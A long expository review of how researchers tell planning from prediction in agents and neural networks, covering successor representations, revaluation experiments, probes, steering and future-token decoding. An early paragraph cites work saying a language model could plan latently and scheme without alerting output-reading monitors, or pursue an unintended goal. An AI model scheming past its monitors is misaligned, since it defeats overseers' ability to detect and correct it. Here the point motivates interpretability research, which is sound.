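# Distinguishing planning from prediction in the internal activity of learned agents

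## Planning, prediction and why a choice cannot tell them apart

An agent plans when it comes up with possible courses of action, evaluates their consequences and uses the results to guide what it does. It predicts when it represents what will probably come next, including its own next action, without comparing alternatives. Both can lead to the same behaviour, so researchers have tried to tell them apart by looking at activity inside the agent, such as the firing of neurons in a rat approaching a fork in a maze, or the numbers an artificial neural network computes on the way to its output.

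Part of the interest comes from AI safety. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) points out that a language model able to plan without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting the monitors that read its output. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) warns that a network that pursues goals through internal reasoning may have learned a goal its designers did not intend, and suggests that knowing how it plans could help them detect the mismatch.

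### Four mechanisms, one turn

Suppose an agent stands at a junction in a small maze. Each corridor has a halfway square and an end square, and the end square holds a reward of 6 on the left and 10 on the right. The agent goes right. At least four mechanisms can produce this turn, and only one of them, search, traces both corridors before the agent moves. An observer who knows the rewards therefore cannot tell from the turn alone whether the agent compared the two routes.

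The simplest mechanism is a cached policy, a stored response to a situation, which the agent learned earlier and uses without considering consequences at the time. Some agents store the response itself ("at this junction, right"). Others store a number for each action, the action value Q, which estimates the total reward that will follow. A common learning rule adjusts the estimate after every step:

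Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the present state, a the action, s′ the next state and a′ an action available there. R(s′) is the reward in that next state, η is the learning rate, and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9 and the reward one step beyond the halfway square, the stored values settle at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for left and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for right. At the junction the agent chooses the action with the larger stored value, using two numbers that summarize future reward but contain no record of where either corridor goes.

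A successor representation stores more. It is a table, M, of how often the agent can expect to visit each future state from the present one, with later visits discounted by γ. Peter Dayan introduced it in 1993, and Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define each entry as

M(s, s̃) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ₊₁ = s̃) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

where E stands for the average over possible futures and the term 1(…) equals 1 when the agent is in state s̃ at that step and 0 otherwise. The agent keeps the rewards in a separate list, R. Multiplying the table by the list gives the value of every state: V = MR. For the small maze the table looks like this.

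| Starting point | Left, halfway | Left, end | Right, halfway | Right, end | Row × rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward on the square* | *0* | *6* | *0* | *10* | |
| Junction, turning left | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Junction, turning right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Junction, past habit half left, half right | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 7.2 |
| Left, halfway | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Right, halfway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

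The maze stops at the end squares, so their rows contain only zeros. The agent never returns to the junction, so the table needs no column for it. To choose, the agent multiplies the two action rows by the rewards, gets 5.4 and 9, and turns right. The row for the junction as a whole depends on the agent's habits. If the agent had been turning right nine times in ten, that row would contain 0.1, 0.09, 0.9 and 0.81, and the junction would have a value of 8.64 instead of 7.2. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same dependence with a rat in a maze, whose row is different when it moves randomly than when it prefers to move right.

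If T is the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the agent's habits, then M = T + γT² + γ²T³ + …, because the nth power of T gives the probabilities of being in each state after n steps. An agent can also learn M directly from experience, without storing T, by making the same kind of small correction that it would use for Q. Either way, M adds up the individual transitions and does not store them separately. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, by Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, places this method between computing values from scratch and storing them ready-made, because the method stores partly computed values. It is an awkward case for any definition of planning because the agent evaluates both actions by where they lead but does not form a route when it chooses.

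The agent may also turn right because it predicts what it usually does. Training has given it a good statistical summary of its own behaviour at this junction, which is to turn right, go straight on, then stop. It computes that this sequence is the most probable and outputs the first step. Language models are the clearest example, because their basic training fits them to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and that prediction serves as the output. Such a network can represent several future steps, so a researcher who examined its activity would find something that looks very much like a plan. But the network need not represent a second route or use the figures 6 and 10 anywhere in its computation.

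Search requires a transition model, which is knowledge of which state each action leads to. The agent runs this model forward from the junction. A left turn leads to the halfway square, then to the end square and a reward of 6, worth 5.4 after discounting. A right turn leads in the same number of steps to a reward of 10, worth 9. The agent compares the two values and goes right. Search is more flexible than the stored methods, because the agent can use a transition model to answer almost any question about the future, but it takes more time. As Carvalho and colleagues explain, the number of simulated runs needed to evaluate a policy this way grows exponentially with their length. For example, a maze with two exits at each of ten successive junctions has 1,024 routes. Practical search algorithms therefore work only from the present state and use heuristics to decide which branches to follow.

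All four agents have now turned right. Behavioural tests could distinguish them by moving a reward or blocking a corridor, but the single turn looks the same in each case. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, calls this behavioural underdetermination: a correct choice does not uniquely establish the process behind it, and real agents may also mix several processes. Even perfect accuracy would not identify the process. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give the example of a program that predicts every next position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences. Its predictions are always correct, but few people would say that it has a model of the game.

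### What counts as planning, look-ahead and search

We know that MuZero, a game-playing program, plans because its designers built it to run a tree search over an explicit model of its environment. It is harder to tell whether "model-free" agents plan, because they learn from trial and reward and have no built-in model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) needed a definition of planning that could apply to such an agent. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make a level unsolvable with one wrong push.

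Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. To count as planning, an agent must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. This is close to older usage. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and neuroscientists such as Mattar and Lengyel define it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, the usual definition also requires the agent to consult a world model. Bush and colleagues drop this requirement and let the agent predict consequences by any method. They also restrict the term to planning at the moment of decision, which excludes an agent that used a model during training to improve its stored responses and now only retrieves them.

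The three conditions sort the cases at the junction fairly well. Only the search meets all three. The cached policy involves no plan. The habit forecast may contain a sequence of future actions, and that sequence determines the turn, but the agent never evaluates it. The successor representation involves evaluation but no sequence, so it narrowly fails to meet the conditions.

Taufeeque and colleagues studied the same type of Sokoban network but used different definitions. They define a plan as just a sequence of future actions. A network "causally represents" a plan if a simple model, such as logistic regression, can extract the plan from the network's internal state with sufficient accuracy, and if changing that state changes the agent's later actions so that they still match what the simple model extracts. They define search separately. A network searches if it produces more than one plan,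 finished or unfinished, judges each by how it expects the plan to turn out, and picks the one it values most.

The two schemes classify the forecasting agent differently. Its expected route (right, straight on, stop) could satisfy both parts of the definition of a causally represented plan, because a researcher could read it out and change the turn by editing it. That definition doesn't require the agent to have evaluated anything, but Bush and colleagues would want evidence that it did, such as signs that the agent avoids or improves bad plans.

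They also differ on agents that revise their plans. Imagine an agent that first drafts a left turn, finds that the left corridor yields only 6, and replaces the draft with a right turn. It has formed a plan, evaluated it and acted on the result, so it plans in Bush and colleagues' sense. Whether it searches is less clear, because it never held the two plans at the same time and may not have assigned a value to each. The two teams reached different conclusions about whether their Sokoban networks search, partly because they differed on what counts as search.

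Hanna and Ameisen offer a third definition, made for language models. They require an internal representation of a particular word or concept that causes the model to produce it at some position after the next token (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to write a context in which that word fits (backward planning). In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning only, because the model would have written "is" anyway. There could be backward planning if the coming noun determined whether the model wrote "a" or "an". Neither condition requires the model to consider rival words or compare them, so a language model could pass this test with a single goal and no search.

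Look-ahead is broader than any of these. It means using represented future steps to choose the present one, whether or not the agent compares several futures. An agent at the junction might trace only the right corridor, find the 10, judge it good enough and take that corridor. It would have looked ahead but not searched, because it compared no paths. On Bush and colleagues' account, it would also have planned, if checking the 10 against some standard counts as evaluation.

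Research on chess shows why the term is useful. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) found that the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero uses information about later moves when it picks the current one. They examined a single line of play and said they had not tested whether the network compares different lines. Cruz (2025) later took up that question in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and reported evidence that the network considers more than one line.

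### Content, computation and causal use

Defining planning does not settle what a given measurement has shown. Sion separates three claims that are easy to confuse and argues that each needs its own evidence. The first is that the agent contains future-directed content, which is information about possible later states, such as the fact that the right corridor ends in a reward. The second is that the agent performs computation over that content, meaning operations that construct, update or reorganise it. The third is causal use, meaning that the content contributes to the choice.

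An agent's internal activity can contain information that the agent is not computing with at the time. The successor representation has had an entry for the end of the left corridor since training, though the agent never goes there on this run. Hanna and Ameisen give the simpler example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A researcher could probably read many of its future outputs from its internal activity, though continuing the series takes no planning. A language model's input can also mislead researchers. A written description of a maze contains every route, so an outside decoder may be able to use traces of the text inside the model to reconstruct a route that the model never worked out. A related problem in Sion's own experiments was that the decoder could infer the unchosen route by elimination.

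Information about an unchosen alternative, a course of action that was available but not taken, is stronger evidence of comparison, but it is not conclusive. As Sion observes, a probability distribution can itself represent several possible futures. A forecast of "right, 90 per cent; left, 10 per cent" includes both turns, and an agent can hold it without evaluating where either one leads.

An agent may also calculate the outcomes of its options without using them to choose. It might work out that the left corridor is worth 5.4 and the right corridor 9, but turn right out of stored habit. As long as habit and calculation agree, an observer couldn't tell which one determined the turn. If the two rewards were swapped, the calculation would favour left, but the agent would still turn right. Something similar seems to happen in chess. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a network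 in which learned priors, meaning preferences built up in training, override look-ahead.

Editing internal activity can also change the choice of an agent that does not plan. Lowering the cached-value agent's stored number for "right" from 9 to 3 makes it turn left. This proves that the number guides the choice, but the agent still has no route, simulation or plan. Such an experiment therefore establishes that whatever the experimenter changed has a causal role in the behaviour. To conclude that the agent planned, one also needs to know that the altered activity represented a possible future, that the edit changed nothing else, and that the agent had done some evaluation.

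Negative results need similar care. A failure to find an unchosen route shows only that a particular instrument did not detect one in the activity examined. The route may exist in a form the instrument could not read. Sion does not dismiss every null result, however. If an instrument is known to detect comparable information, its failure should count against the specific hypothesis under test.

### How researchers look inside a network

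A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they are what differs inside the network between one situation and another.

The arithmetic proceeds in layers, each of which combines activations from earlier layers according to its weights and passes on the result. Researchers can compare layers to see at what stage a piece of information becomes available. Sion cautions that layers are stages of processing, not moments in time, so a route that grows clearer from layer to layer is not necessarily equivalent to a sweep of neural activity in a rat.

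Some networks are also recurrent, meaning they feed activations back into themselves and apply the same weights again. In the studies by Bush and colleagues and by Taufeeque and colleagues, the main Sokoban network has three layers and runs through them three times before every move, with each pass called a "tick". Recurrence lets researchers test whether a supposed plan develops, and perhaps improves, as the network runs for more ticks.

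To find out whether activations contain information about some property, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. At the junction, one could record the network's activations on a thousand runs, label each run "will go left" or "will go right", and train the probe to predict the label. A linear probe computes a score for each label, *l* = *w* · *g*, where *g* is the list of activations and *w* is the list of learned weights for that label, and picks the label with the highest score. Researchers can use it to test whether a weighted sum of the activations is enough to predict the property.

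The probe must be simple because, as Li and colleagues explain, a sufficiently complex one could compute the property itself. Its success would then show only that the input contained enough information. They also check whether an equally simple probe does just as well on the raw input. If it does, the representation was already in the data and the network did not learn it. The risk that the probe computes the answer itself is greater for whole plans, because a decoder that produces a route step by step can predict each step from the one before. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore uses a decoder that must produce the entire plan at once from a fixed set of activations, which limits how much planning the decoder can do itself.

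Even a good probe can't show that a network uses the information it decodes, because the network may carry that information without using it. Researchers test for use by intervening on the activations. In activation patching, they replace activations in one run with those from another and see how the output changes, to find which activations carry the difference between the two situations. Suppose the rewards are swapped in a second run, so that the 10 is now on the left. A researcher copies one group of activations from that run into the original run and leaves everything else as it was. If the agent now turns left, the copied group carries information on which the choice depends.

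Steering adds a vector *w* to the activations *g* to push the network towards a chosen representation, giving *g*′ = *g* + *w*. The vector often comes from a probe. For example, adding the probe's vector for "left" should make the network represent a left turn. Researchers use steering to test whether imposing a representation produces the expected behaviour. The strength of the push needs tuning. When Taufeeque and colleagues steered their Sokoban agent, too weak a push could fail to produce the intended action, and too strong a push could make the agent act at random.

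Ablation removes part of a network or sets it to zero to test whether the output depends on that part. Jenner and colleagues used it in chess to cut a single path that carries information between squares. Hanna and Ameisen also tried the reverse in cases where a language model failed. They multiplied by five the activations that seemed to represent the planned word, to see whether the model would then succeed.

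Any intervention, if large enough, will change a network's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Researchers usually check for this by repeating the experiment with a random target. Bush and colleagues steered with random vectors of similar size to the real ones. Hanna and Ameisen found that zeroing randomly selected components also occasionally harmed performance, but amplifying random components did not improve it. Correcting a wrong answer by strengthening a supposed plan is therefore much stronger evidence than spoiling a correct answer by removing one.

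## What changed rewards, changed routes and extra thinking time reveal

The four agents at the junction begin to differ when an experimenter changes the maze and lets them learn of the change elsewhere.

### Two changes to one maze

Suppose the experimenter cuts the reward at the right-hand end from 10 to 2. She puts the agent on the right halfway square a few times, so that it walks to the end and finds the smaller reward. Then she returns it to the junction. A left turn is still worth 5.4, but a right turn is now worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

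The agent that searches turns left immediately, because its simulated run down the right corridor now ends in a 2. The agent with a successor representation also turns left, because it multiplies its unchanged table by the new list of rewards and gets 1.8 for the right turn. The agent with a cached policy turns right. It has learned that the halfway square is worth less, but the 9 it stored for turning right at the junction changes only when it makes that turn again. With a learning rate of 0.1, it needs seven more right turns before the stored value drops below 5.4. The agent that forecasts its own habits also turns right, because it has always done so.

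Now the experimenter restores the 10 and swaps where the corridors lead, so that the left halfway square leads to the 10 and the right one to the 6. She again lets the agent discover the change from the halfway squares. Turning left is now worth 9 and turning right is worth 5.4, so the searching agent turns left. This time the agent using the successor representation turns right and gets the 6. It has corrected the table's rows for the halfway squares, but the rows for the two turns at the junction still pair each turn with its old destination, so it calculates 5.4 for left and 9 for right.

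| Mechanism | After the reward cut | After the corridor swap |
|---|---|---|
| Cached policy | Right (wrong) | Right (wrong) |
| Forecast of own habits | Right (wrong) | Right (wrong) |
| Successor representation | Left (correct) | Right (wrong) |
| Search | Left (correct) | Left (correct) |

These results distinguish planning from prediction only if the change is new to the agent. An agent trained on thousands of mazes with different, visible rewards could have stored a response to each pattern of rewards, or learned to predict that it turns left whenever the right-hand reward is small. It would then pass the first test without evaluating anything.

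### How people respond

Momennejad and colleagues gave people both tests in 2017. In their first experiment, 58 participants played 20 short games. Each game had two sequences of three pictures, with a reward at the end of each, and participants first learned which sequence led to the larger reward. The second phase started from the middle pictures, so participants didn't see the opening pictures again while learning about any change. The rewards swapped places in eight games, the links between the middle and final pictures swapped in another eight, and nothing changed in the remaining four. Participants then rated which opening picture they preferred.

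Both swaps changed the values of the opening pictures equally, so search predicts equal shifts in preference. A pure successor representation predicts a shift after the reward change and none after the link change. Participants' preferences shifted more after a reward change than after a link change (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01), but still shifted far more after a link change than in the unchanged games (t(57) = 9.05, p < 0.001). Participants also took longer to answer after link changes. A model that combined a successor representation with model-based evaluation, which computes values from the individual transitions, fitted the ratings better than either method alone.

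Ease of learning doesn't explain why people adapted better to new rewards than to new links. The team tested this in a second experiment, in which participants chose their way through the rooms of a castle. They recruited 115 people online and excluded 27 who had not learned the task. In one condition, a large new reward changed the best choice in a middle room, and so changed where the first choice should lead. Participants had only a reward to learn about, but a successor representation would still fail because its predictions from the first room reflected their old choices. Participants did about as poorly here as when the links changed. The odds that they switched their first choice were about 1.9 times higher after an ordinary reward change than in this condition, and 2.2 times higher than after a link change.

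The experiments don't establish how people build such a table. In *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) note that researchers have often assumed a particular learning rule without testing it, and they use reaction times to compare that rule with alternatives.

Even an agent that passes both tests need not search when it chooses. It could update its stored values beforehand, by replaying remembered experiences during a pause. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* investigates this possibility in people, drawing on Dyna, a family of algorithms that learn from replayed experience. After learning that the halfway square on the left now leads to the 10, an agent could replay "turn left, reach the halfway square". Each replay would raise its stored value for left from 5.4 towards 9, and similar replays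 would lower the value for right. When it returned to the junction, it could make the correct turn by comparing the two stored values. Such an agent uses a model, but it does not meet Bush and colleagues' definition, which requires planning at the moment of decision.

### Habits that imitate planning

A revaluation test yields only one informative choice per change, but the "two-step task" that Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* yields hundreds. A person first chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to state *a* 70 per cent of the time and to state *b* otherwise, and option B does the reverse. In either state, the person then chooses between two options whose chances of reward drift slowly over the session.

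Trials with a rare transition are the most informative. Suppose someone chooses A, lands in *b* and wins money. A person who relies on cached values will tend to choose A again, because A led to a win. Someone who uses the transition model will see that *b* is now more attractive and that B is the better way to reach it. If the win raises the value of *b* by 0.1, it adds 0.07 to the value of B and only 0.03 to the value of A.

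Seventeen people completed about 200 trials each, and as a group they showed both tendencies. In the model that best fitted their choices, the median weight was 39 per cent on model-based values and 61 per cent on cached ones. Brain scans showed a similar mixture in the ventral striatum, which researchers had associated with cached-value learning. The signal there was more model-based in people whose choices were more model-based.

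Momennejad and colleagues point out that the two-step task cannot separate search from a successor representation because only the rewards change. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, found a more basic problem, that some agents can produce the planning pattern without looking ahead. They simulated agents on a simplified version of the task, with one option in each second state and reward probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent that swapped between blocks of trials.

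One such pattern was a statistical artefact that made an agent appear to take the transitions into account when it actually ignored them. When the agent strongly preferred an option, that option was usually correct, and correct choices more often led to a common transition with a reward or a rare one without. The agent tended to repeat its choice after these trials, but only because it had already strongly preferred that option. Akam and colleagues removed the artefact by including in the analysis whether each choice had been correct.

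Statistical correction does not help with an agent that has learned a more complex habit. The "reward-as-cue" agent described by Akam and colleagues stores four responses: choose A after a reward in *a* or a failure in *b*, and choose B after a reward in *b* or a failure in *a*. If it chooses A, lands in *b* and is rewarded, it switches to B, just as a planner would. Researchers can detect this agent by looking at earlier trials, because only the latest trial affects its choice. A "latent-state" agent, which keeps a running estimate of which state currently gives more reward and has a fixed response for each case, is harder to detect. Its choices resembled a planner's even over longer histories, and it earned about as much reward. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting a model of each to the choices, but this works only if the researcher has thought of the habit the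 agent is using.

The original task also gives people little reason to plan. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, the model-based agent won on 55.7 per cent of trials and the cached-value agent on 55.8. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also finds that planning does not improve accuracy on this task. Planning helps more in the simplified task (64.9 per cent against 59.4), but so do the habits that imitate it. Akam and colleagues accept that people who know the task's structure in advance do use a model. Their concern applies more to animals, which may learn these habits over long training. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a later version that occasionally reverses which transitions are common. After a reversal, a fixed rule such as "reward in *a*, so choose A" gives the wrong answer.

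### Agents without a built-in model

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the recurrent Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues later examined. They judged planning by behaviour alone, and asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to copy a planner almost perfectly. They proposed that a planning agent should generalise to new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra thinking time.

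The network did well on the first two criteria. Guez and colleagues compared the full network with a smaller one that had a single layer and one tick per move. When trained on only 10,000 levels, both networks had a lower success rate on new levels than on training levels, by 6.5 percentage points for the full network and 33.5 for the smaller one. Both had trained on levels with four boxes. On levels with seven, the full network's success rate fell by 3.5 points and the smaller network's by 18.5.

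This is good evidence against memorised solutions, but it doesn't show that the agent plans. An earlier agent, built to simulate the future, lost 34 points on levels with seven boxes, so it generalised worse than this one, which may not look ahead. Guez and colleagues also mention research outside reinforcement learning in which how well a network generalises depends largely on its architecture and the kind of data it learns from. The full network may therefore have learned better rules of thumb for recognising good pushes.

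Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, found planning-like behaviour in a less puzzle-like setting. Their agents had no built-in model and had to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. They could see only a small part of a large arena, which was new in every episode. The agents first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to food patches they had already found. They preferred patches where they had eaten less often, which suggests that they took depletion into account. Networks without recurrence did much worse, so memory mattered. But an agent could behave this way by remembering where the patches were and heading for the one with the best record, without simulating what would happen at any of them.

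### Extra thinking time

For the third criterion, Guez and colleagues gave trained networks up to ten extra steps at the start of a level. During these steps the picture stayed the same and the networks' actions had no effect. The networks solved about 5 per cent more medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network without the grid-like layout did not improve. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy and measured a gain of 4.7 percentage points from six extra steps, with a slight decline beyond sixteen.

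A lookup table would gain nothing from seeing the same picture twice, so the result counts against the simplest kind of cached policy. Search could explain it, since more time would allow the agent to examine more routes, but so could several other processes:

- **Spreading information.** Each pass through the network mostly combines information from nearby squares. The network may need several passes before a wall on one side of the level can affect a decision on the other.
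- **Spreading values.** In the small maze, one pass could carry the 6 and the 10 back to the halfway squares, and a second could carry 5.4 and 9 back to the junction. The agent would then choose correctly without ever having generated a complete route.
- **Refining one plan.** The network could draft a single solution and repair it step by step, without comparing it with a rival.
- **Settling.** A recurrent network starts each level with no useful memory of it, and its stored responses may be unreliable until its activity has adjusted to the new picture.

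Taufeeque and colleagues' results narrow these down a little. The extra time helped more on levels with longer solutions. On levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it often went wrong without that time by pushing the first box onto a target about four steps too early. It also seemed to gain thinking time by walking in circles before touching a box. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75 per cent of the circles in the first five moves. Together with probes that show its plan improving during the pause, this suggests that the agent does more than settle. However, the benefit of extra time did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine on the same level. This is weak evidence against search, because a network could search very differently from A*.

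### Having a model without searching it

An agent that can reach many different goals must have learned something about how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a precise version of this claim. They consider an environment that the agent can observe fully, with a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities and a way to get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals made of up to *n* subgoals in sequence, including choices between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

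|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For example, suppose the floor at the junction is slippery and a right turn succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If δ is 0.1, this probability can be estimated to within 0.068 from the choices of any agent that can handle goals of 101 steps. For goals of 401 steps, the margin halves to 0.034.

The proof offers the agent a choice between two goals and observes which one it pursues. For instance, the goals could be "succeed on at most *k* of the next 100 right turns" and "succeed on more than *k*". A competent agent pursues the likelier goal, so if right turns succeed 70% of the time, it will change its choice when *k* is near 70, which reveals the probability. The proof requires goals with several steps, and Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent concerned only with immediate outcomes need not reveal anything about the transitions.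 *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result beyond fully observed environments.

As Richens and colleagues state, the theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses that model to plan. The theorem applies to any agent that performs well enough, whatever its internal design. It would apply to an enormous lookup table that lists the best action for every situation and goal. An outsider could extract the transition probabilities by querying the table, even though the table itself would only retrieve stored actions.

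The successor representation is a smaller example of this. Its table M is enough to calculate the one-step transitions under the agent's habits: T = M(I + γM)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The agent in the small maze therefore had a complete record of where each corridor originally led. It still turned the wrong way after the swap because it chose by multiplying stored totals by rewards and never used the individual transitions to work out a new route.

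## Decoding future steps from a network's activations

The agent's wrong turn after the corridor swap did not show how much it had stored about the maze. Researchers use probes to look for such information inside a network, and have trained probes to decode future steps such as chess moves, rhyme words and routes that an agent did not choose.

### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe for a future step, a researcher pairs the network's activations *h* at one moment with a label for what happened *k* steps later. In the small maze, the label could be the square the agent occupied two steps after the junction. A linear probe converts the activations into a probability for every label:

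p = softmax(A*h* + b)

The matrix A has one row of weights per label, b has one constant per label, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add to 1. If "right end" scores 2 and "left end" scores 0, the probabilities are e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88 and 0.12. Training adjusts A and b to make the correct labels more probable, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on runs left out of training.

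Accuracy is a poor score when one outcome dominates. If the agent turns right nine times in ten, a probe that always predicts "right" is 90 per cent accurate without using the activations at all. Many studies therefore use the F1 score, which combines two proportions for each label. For "left", these are the proportion of the probe's "left" predictions that were correct and the proportion of actual left turns that it predicted. This probe gets an F1 score of 0.95 for "right" and 0 for "left", an average of 0.47.

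### Controls

A probe on a network's activations may get a high F1 score mostly because the raw input already contains the information, which is why the comparison with a probe on the raw input matters. Li and colleagues give the example of a table that counts how often words occur near each other. Such tables already contain, in roughly linear form, relations such as that between a country and its capital. A researcher who finds the same relations inside a language model may only have rediscovered a property of the text.

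Researchers can also compare the trained network with an untrained one, whose random weights scramble the input but may preserve most of the information in it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information. If a probe does as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, training has not made the property any easier to decode. For predictions of text, researchers also use baselines built from word frequencies, such as a bigram baseline, which guesses the token that most often follows the current one.

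Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure how much of a probe's score comes from its ability to memorise. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language network, for each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. For their control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

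| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large nonlinear probe do equally well on real tags. But the nonlinear probe can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's score. Dropout, the most popular method of regularising probes at the time, did not reliably help.

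If successes are more common early in a sequence, a probe for future steps can also score well just by detecting an activation's position in the sequence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests for this with probes that predict whether patching in a given set of activations will succeed. One control gives all the activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, so they had learned more than position.

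*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. It tested a type of probe that reached 74.5 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. Random tags are easier to memorise if the network represents each word's identity clearly. Hewitt and Liang's own results fit this objection, because the same probes were more selective on ELMo's second layer than on its first, where word identity may be easier to read. Low selectivity is thus a reason for doubt but doesn't prove that the property is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, similarly says that one cannot tell what a probe has exploited when its selectivity is low.

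### Reading future tokens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to decode tokens several positions ahead from a language model's activations at a single token in one layer. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Given the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, the model writes "New York City", and they asked whether the activations at "in" already contain information about "York".

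They trained linear probes and also copied the activations into a run on an unrelated prompt to see whether the model would write "New York City" there. The copying worked best when they replaced the unrelated prompt's words with ten vectors trained to bring out the information. At its best, this method recovered later tokens with more than 48 per cent accuracy, against 20.1 per cent for a bigram baseline. For the token after next, accuracy rose from 26 per cent when the model was unsure of its next token to 95 per cent when it was nearly certain.

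These figures probably overstate how much information about later tokens the activations at "in" contain. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly. The trained prompt also uses the rest of GPT-J, which receives the intervening tokens, so the model has already been given "New" when it predicts "York".

Pal and colleagues did not call their finding planning, and even a stronger result would not have justified the word. The counting model that Hanna and Ameisen describe, which prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, shows why. If the model keeps the current number in a single activation, *h*, and its only rule is to add 2 and print, the number it will print *k* steps later is *h* + 2*k*. A linear probe with a weight of 1 and a constant of 2*k* can therefore decode that number perfectly for any *k*. When *h* is 6, the probe for five steps ahead gives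 16, but the model will not compute 16 until it has printed 14.

The usual controls would not reveal the mistake. If the input spelled the numbers out in words, a linear probe on the letters would fail. A linear probe on a single activation could not memorise random labels for many numbers, so selectivity would be high. Even an intervention would appear to succeed, because changing *h* from 6 to 10 would raise every later output by 4. The model has learned to represent the present number, which determines the later ones.

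### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Real text is less regular than a list of even numbers, so it is less obvious why a network trained to predict the next token should carry information about later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. Under pre-caching, the network computes features because they will be useful for later tokens, even if they don't help it predict the next one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, it computes only features that help predict the next token, and these happen to be useful for later tokens too.

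Both are possible because of how a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns. It applies the same weights at every token, and each position can read activations from earlier positions. Training reduces the total loss, a measure of prediction error summed over all positions. If θᵢ stands for the weights as used at position *i*, and ℓⱼ for the loss at position *j*, the training signal is the sum

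Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, over all *j* ≥ *i*

The terms with *j* = *i* improve the current prediction, while those with *j* > *i* encourage pre-caching by changing what the network computes at position *i* to improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues' "myopic" training removes the *j* > *i* terms. A myopic network can still use activations from earlier positions, but it isn't trained to make those activations useful for later predictions. The myopia gap, the difference in loss between a myopic network and an ordinary one, measures how much pre-caching helps.

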